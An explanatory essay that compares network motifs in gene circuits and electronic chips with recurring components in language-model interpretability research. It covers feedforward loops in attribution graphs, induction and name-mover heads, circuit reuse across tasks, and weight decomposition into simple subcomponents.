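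Milo and colleagues responded to Artzy-Randrup's comment in the same issue of *Science*. Their original study had already shown that adding, removing or moving 20% of the arrows did not change which patterns were significant. This protects against errors in the data, but it doesn't help if the comparison itself is wrong. Later researchers looked for evidence that simple random growth could not reproduce. *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles* (2018) examined how feedforward loops share nodes with one another, and found biases that neither random wiring nor random copying of nodes produced. However, neither of those random models includes distance or a fixed direction, the causes that Artzy-Randrup and colleagues had proposed.

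I think the objection refutes the claim that an over-represented pattern must exist because of its function. It is weaker against using motifs to sort similar networks into classes. Milo and colleagues compared both kinds of chip with random networks generated by the same method, so something about the chips must account for their different loops.

### One wiring, many functions

Even if a pattern is common for a good reason, a reader who recognises it may not know what it does. In *Network motifs*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) simulated the bi-fan in yeast, where two genes each regulate the same two others. They used about 30 equations for how molecules bind and how fast cells make protein, then varied whether each gene promoted or repressed its targets and how the two signals combined. With identical wiring, one version passed its two inputs straight through to the outputs, another switched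 on an output gene only when both inputs were present, and a third did so when either was present. The researchers concluded that wiring reveals little about function without measurements of how strong and how fast the interactions are.

The result holds for three-gene patterns in general. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015) examined nearly 17 million simple on-off models of three genes, covering the 104 wirings that are possible when genes can also regulate themselves. Every wiring could produce at least 12 different patterns of gene activity, and 93 could produce more than a hundred.

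Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied that this definition of function is too detailed. They looked at broader properties of the same 104 wirings, such as how evenly the possible starting states divide among the end states and how much the lengths of repeating cycles vary, and argued that wiring does determine these. Both findings can be true, since wiring can limit the range of behaviour without determining a single behaviour. But to predict the effect of removing a node, a reader needs to know the particular behaviour.

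Artificial networks give a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the wiring fixed and train the weights. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, did this for all 4,096 ways of wiring four artificial neurons, training each wiring separately on each of the 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four inputs. With some wirings the network learned almost none of the functions, and with others it learned nearly all of them. Feedback loops of two or three neurons helped a great deal, and a few simple statistics of the wiring predicted how well a network would do. But when a network with a given wiring can learn nearly all the functions, a reader who sees only the wiring can infer hardly anything about which function the trained network computes.

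The signs of the connections carry some of the missing information. Each of the three arrows in a gene feedforward loop can promote or repress, which gives eight types. A loop is coherent if its direct and indirect paths push the same way, and incoherent if they push in opposite ways. *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization* (2005) notes that only two types are common in *E. coli* and yeast, although all eight are equally stable. One common type has three promoting arrows. If 80% of all arrows were promoting, 51% of loops would be this type by chance alone. In the other common type, A promotes B and C while B represses C. Chance explains this type less easily, because the two other types with exactly one repressing arrow are rarer.

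Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, tried to explain the order of abundance of all eight types. They calculated how much a loop's output reveals about its input, then separated out the part that arises because the two paths interact. With one plausible set of reaction rates, the size of this part roughly matched the order in *E. coli*, but not in yeast. They then used a program to search for rates that would produce each organism's order, and it found some. Because the search was aimed at those orders, its success shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't test it. The researchers also accept that loops can become common without benefiting the cell.

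### Feedforward loops in attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic note that one node of an attribution graph often influences another through several paths of different lengths, and that this corresponds to what Alon calls a coherent feedforward loop. They base this on reading individual graphs, and no reviewed count across many attribution graphs seems to exist. But much of what such a count would show follows from the way the graphs are built.

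In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and never back to an earlier word. An attribution graph therefore has no two-way connections or feedback loops, so only four of the 13 three-node patterns can occur: the chain, one node acting on two others, two nodes acting on a third, and the feedforward loop. Any three nodes that are all connected to one another must form a feedforward loop.

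Attribution graphs are also dense. Suppose a pruned graph has 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, which is within the range that Ameisen and colleagues describe. About 45% of all pairs of nodes would then be connected. If the edges were spread evenly, about 9% of all trios would be fully connected, forming roughly 395,000 feedforward loops, and each node would belong to nearly 4,000 of them. The chip s15850 has 424 loops among its 10,383 nodes, so at most 12% of its nodes belong to any loop. A loop marks a particular place on the chip, much as a rectifier does on a schematic. In the attribution graph, loops would overlap so heavily that nobody could use them to divide the graph into chunks.

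A high z-score wouldn't make the loop more informative, because it could result from the choice of random model. If three nodes are all connected to each other and each edge's direction is random, six of the eight possible combinations are feedforward loops and two are feedback loops. If all edges run forward, every such triangle is a feedforward loop, so the graph has a third more of them than one with random directions. Keeping each node's numbers of incoming and outgoing edges in the random graphs removes part of this excess, since nodes in early layers have more outgoing edges. But among hundreds of thousands of loops, even a small excess can be many standard deviations. A fair comparison would use random graphs that keep every edge running forward, as in the second version of the six-node example.

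Many loops could also come from features with nearly the same function. A hand-made supernode in Patel and colleagues' comparison had about five features. If those features sit in successive layers, if each promotes all the later ones, and if a single earlier feature feeds all five, then the six nodes contain 20 feedforward loops. A reader would see those six nodes as a single step, such as "Dallas" to "Texas".

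Researchers also can't assume that the loop has the same function in a model as in biology. In genes, it filters out short pulses because B takes time to build up, but an attribution graph covers one prompt and has no comparable delay. Whether C needs both paths depends on how much each contributes. If a feature becomes active when its total input passes 5, it needs both paths when the direct one contributes 3 and the indirect one 4. With the same wiring but contributions of 6 and 7, either path is enough. This is a much simpler case of Ingram and colleagues' point about the bi-fan.

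Counting loops between supernodes would remove most of the duplicates and leave the Dallas diagram with one loop that someone could describe in a sentence. A person who recognised it would know that "Dallas" reaches "Austin" by two routes, but would still have to compare the strengths of those routes to predict the effect of suppressing "Texas".

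## Model components that recur across tasks

A technician who recognises a rectifier knows what it does, but a reader who spots a feedforward loop in a graph still has to work out its function there, because feedforward loops can have many different functions. To read model circuits the way technicians read schematics, researchers would need functional motifs, which are recurring patterns defined by what they do. The best-known candidates involve attention heads.

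A transformer is a stack of layers, each with attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The heads, 6 to 32 per layer in the models below, copy information from earlier words to later ones. The MLP block contains thousands of neurons and processes the information at each word separately. Most of the attribution graphs described so far replace the MLP blocks with features and treat the heads as fixed, so the heads don't appear as nodes.

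### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a text contains the words "kettle piano" and, much later, "kettle" again. Nothing in ordinary English makes "piano" likely at that point, but a model can predict it by copying what came after "kettle" last time. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how two heads in different layers do this:

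1. At "piano", a head in an early layer copies information from the word just before it. Researchers call this a previous-token head. The model's internal state at "piano" now includes a record that the preceding word was "kettle".
2. At the second "kettle", the induction head, in a later layer, compares the current word with these records. The record at "piano" matches, so the head takes most of its information from there.
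3. The induction head copies "piano" forward, which raises its probability as the next word.

The same two heads can do this with any pair of words, so someone who has learned the pattern has only two slots to fill, much as with a chess template. They can also predict that the copying should fail if researchers switch off the previous-token head, because the induction head would have no records to match.

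### Choosing the right name

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an English model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model detects that one name appears twice, reduces attention to that name, and copies the other one. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists the types of attention head that carry out these steps.

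| Type of head | Job in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | records at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate-token | detects at the second "Susan" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | detects the repetition by a different route, using the previous-token records |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | reduces the attention that name movers give to both occurrences of "Susan" |
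| Name mover | copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | lowers the probability of the names |

This was one of the first times anyone worked out nearly all of a model circuit, but the model dates from 2019 and the task covers a single type of sentence. Later studies have mostly confirmed the types of head found in that circuit.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same types in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. They ran 50 English and 50 Chinese sentences through the model and measured how often each head made a large contribution. These frequencies correlated at .72 between the two languages, compared with .48 between the indirect-object task and an unrelated task on past-tense verbs, both in English. The important heads also performed the same functions as in GPT-2 small.

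Zhang and colleagues then compared two models with the same architecture that other people had trained separately, GPT-2 small on English and a version of the CPM model on Chinese. The two circuits were largely the same, although only the English one had negative name movers and only the Chinese one had a "copy suppression" head. The Chinese model often failed at the task, ranking the correct name first in only 57.5% of the sentences, against 97.5% for GPT-2 small. Zhang and colleagues also tested for the types of head that Wang's group had already described, which made them more likely to find those types than new ones. Even so, the two models mostly learned the same solution, though they could easily have learned different ones.

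The same types of head also persist through training and across model sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. Different heads could take over a job during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The abilities and the components behind them also emerged at similar points in models of different sizes. A reader can therefore expect some head to act as the name mover, but not always the same one.

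### Kinds of feature in attribution graphs

Features also seem to come in recurring kinds. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute model with 30 million features, far too many for anyone to learn one by one, but the same few roles recur in their graphs. Three are familiar from the Dallas graph: input features for particular words, more abstract features such as "Texas", and "say X" features that promote an output. A fourth is the default response, which is active unless other features suppress it. For example, features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for a familiar person or a known answer suppress them.

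Default responses are probably the most useful of these for a reader to know. An attribution graph contains only active features, so when the model declines to answer a question about an unfamiliar person, the graph omits the inactive feature that would have suppressed the default refusal. A reader who knows the pattern can ask which feature is missing instead of looking for a cause only among the visible nodes.

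The roles also seem to behave like slots. Birardi and Paulo replaced one state with another. Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in places that aren't American states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. The middle step of the Dallas graph seems to accept many different places but to work best with states, as we would expect of a slot for one type of item.

Other patterns are less dependable. In a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing or replacing such features changed the rhyme, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, and suggest that the substitute may have missed some or that the model may not always plan.

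All these patterns come from case studies that Lindsey and colleagues chose because the method worked on them. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The cases show that these patterns exist, but nobody knows how much of an ordinary graph they account for.

### Do different tasks use different parts?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the parts of a model circuit recur from prompt to prompt, and whether they belong to one task or to all. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without training to follow instructions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and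 a hard set of school science questions.

The researchers found the circuits automatically. For each prompt, they made a partner with a different correct answer, for example by swapping in another sum. They then estimated how much each part's response to the change in the prompt affected the probability of the correct answer, and kept the top 10% of parts. They did this for 1,000 prompts per task and defined the task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of them. They tested the circuits on 200 other prompts.

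They treated "parts" in two ways. In one, a part was a whole attention head or MLP block, which gave between 234 and 1,188 parts per model. In the other, it was a single neuron in an MLP block, which gave at least 229,000. They used three measures:

- Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 24 parts and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse is 87.5%.
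- Necessity compares removing the circuit with removing as many randomly chosen parts of the same types. It is the difference in accuracy, divided by the model's normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task when the researchers remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove the circuits of the other five tasks.

In a hypothetical example, removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 59 on average. The specificity gap is then one point, so the addition circuit is barely specific to addition. The table gives results for the two methods of scoring parts, integrated gradients and relevance patching. The reuse column shows medians, and the other two show averages.

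| Parts | Scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Heads and MLP blocks recurred reliably from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons were fairly specific to a task, but hardly any of the neurons in one prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit.

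Li and Subramani used integrated gradients to find circuits for different tasks and compared them in pairs. Of the heads and blocks in at least one of the two circuits, an average of 56% were in both. When they kept the task the same and changed the scoring method, the overlap was 23%. The choice of method therefore affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and the other three were attention heads. At the last word of the prompt, one head gave 76% of its attention to the marker that opens every text and only 10% to the body of the prompt. Another concentrated on the words that mattered most for the task, such as the digits in a sum or the names in the indirect-object sentences. The third divided its attention between the opening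 marker and the body, and in the multiple-choice tasks it gave more attention to the answer labels than most heads do.

Few parts were specific to one task. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately removed the parts common to both circuits and the parts found in only one, this time counting only parts that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Removing the common parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing parts found in only one task's circuit usually hurt the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was the addition-only parts, whose removal cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

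Some of the overlap comes from the 10% cut-off. A Gemma 2 2B circuit had about 24 parts, including 20 or more of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of those blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the circuits overlapped less in the Llama and Qwen models, and the specificity gaps there were still below three points with integrated gradients. The test is also crude, because removing a dozen or more MLP blocks will damage almost anything a model does, just as removing the power supply stops both a radio and an amplifier.

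### Prompts with the same pattern and different names

Li and Subramani also repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using trained features similar to those in attribution graphs. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while reuse of heads and blocks was above 90% on every task. The features were about as specific as neurons, but a task's circuit needed only a tenth as many (226 on average, against 2,242). Features therefore give a shorter description of a task, but most features that matter for one prompt don't recur in the next.

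In the indirect-object task, at least half of the prompts had 256 features in common. When Li and Subramani removed all of these, the model still answered every prompt correctly. When they instead removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt.

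This looks like a template with the sentence pattern as its fixed core and the names in its slots. In chess, the core accounts for most of the pieces a player recalls, but here the answer depends on what is in the slots. A reader who had learned to recognise the 256 shared features would therefore know what kind of sentence the model was processing but not how it chose the name.

### A vocabulary, or units that are too large?

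Parts that recur across tasks aren't necessarily a problem. Technicians benefit from learning rectifiers and filters because they appear in chargers, radios and amplifiers. Li and Subramani accept that training may also produce general-purpose parts, which may be worth studying for their own sake. They cite a study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 Medium reused 78% of the heads in its indirect-object circuit for a task about coloured objects. Merullo's team took the overlap as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani reply that the model may need those heads for every task.

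A recurring unit helps a reader only if the reader can name its job. A rectifier does one job in every device, while an MLP block contains thousands of neurons that may do unrelated things. The neuron results suggest that they do, since the circuits for different tasks used mostly the same blocks but almost entirely different neurons within them. Grouping neurons by block is therefore rather like grouping electronic components by which half of the board they sit on. Heads are a better candidate, since people can describe what induction heads and name movers do.

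The low reuse of neurons and features is weaker evidence against a vocabulary than it seems, because Li and Subramani counted only exact repeats. A technician recognises a filter by the types of components in it and their positions, even if he has never seen those particular components. Similarly, the features that select "Mary" in one sentence and "Frodo" in another could have the same role, but a measure of exact repeats would count them as unrelated. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that heads could change while the algorithm stayed the same. No comparable count of roles seems to exist for features.

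The study covers models of up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with very short answers, so larger models might show a different trade-off. Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on the logic task, which is about chance with two possible answers, so removing a circuit could hardly have lowered its accuracy.

### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

Another approach is to make the units simpler, so that each has a single job. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights are zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. After pruning, the circuits for simple tasks had few connections, and many of their units represented something a person could name. However, a sparse model is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits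 readable. The approach also requires training a new model, so it doesn't directly help someone who wants to understand an existing one.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead took apart a model that they had already trained in the ordinary way. Their work at the company Goodfire uses a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They rewrite each of its weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

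$$W \approx u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top + u_3 v_3^\top + \dots$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads the activity in one direction ($v$) and writes to another ($u$). If the incoming activity has nothing in direction $v_1$, the first piece contributes nothing.

A matrix like this can be split in endless ways, so the method searches for a split in which few pieces matter at any one word. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a value and another subtracts 3. Testing only the removal of both would make them seem unimportant, because the value stays the same, but removing either one alone shifts it by 3. To find such cases, the method searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, a procedure Braun and colleagues call adversarial sampling.

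The model ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each word. For comparison, Simon proposed that a chess master knows 50,000 chunks. A larger model would probably need more pieces, but the number doesn't seem to depend on the researchers' settings. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available pieces over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed about the same. By contrast, training a larger set of features tends to split broad features into narrower ones.

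### Six pieces or 150

Braun and colleagues also made attribution graphs from the pieces. They pruned each graph twice, once with adversarial sampling and once without.

| Start of the prompt | Predicted next | Pieces, with adversarial sampling | Pieces, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The princess lost | her | 150 | 6 |
| The prince lost | his | 160 | 6 |
| < u , v | > | 158 | 14 |

The six-piece graph for "The princess lost" is easy to read. Four of the pieces form a path that carries information about female gender from "princess" to the next word. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. With only these six pieces at the relevant positions, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. The same six pieces also work when the sentence begins "The lady lost".

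However, when the program chose the worst combination of the other pieces to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Braun and colleagues explain that the six pieces are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress the model's other predictions. The 150-piece graph kept the probability at 0.443 in the same test, so it is a much better but still incomplete account. Braun's team suspects that a large share of published model circuits have this problem, because researchers usually find them without this kind of adversarial sampling.

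A 150-node graph for a three-word prompt in such a small model is discouraging for anyone hoping to read these graphs node by node, but some nodes do recur. Of the 150 nodes in the "princess" graph, 95 also appeared at the same position in the "prince" graph, including the path from "lost". The two prompts are nearly identical, so this 63% overlap is probably higher than usual. The bracket prompt shares almost no words with them, but one component in the last attention layer, active on almost every word, appears in both its graph and the "princess" graph.

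This work also revises the account of previous-token heads. One head in the model gave about 60% of its attention to the preceding word, so researchers would usually label it a previous-token head. But Braun and colleagues traced the behaviour to a pair of pieces that spans several heads in the same layer. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words. The function recurs as expected, but it isn't confined to one head, so someone who had learned to look for a previous-token head would find only part of the mechanism.

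The decomposition also has limits. When the program searched longer for harmful combinations, the output eventually changed drastically. Running the model on only the pieces the method marks as important worsens its predictions to about the level it had reached after 8% to 12% of its training.

To test whether they understood a single component, Braun and colleagues edited one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed its output to promote the letter "o", which turns a smiley into a surprised face. The edit worked, but it had more side effects than conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples, which achieved the same change. They picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to them, so the test shows that such an edit is possible when a component has one clear job, but not how often that is the case.
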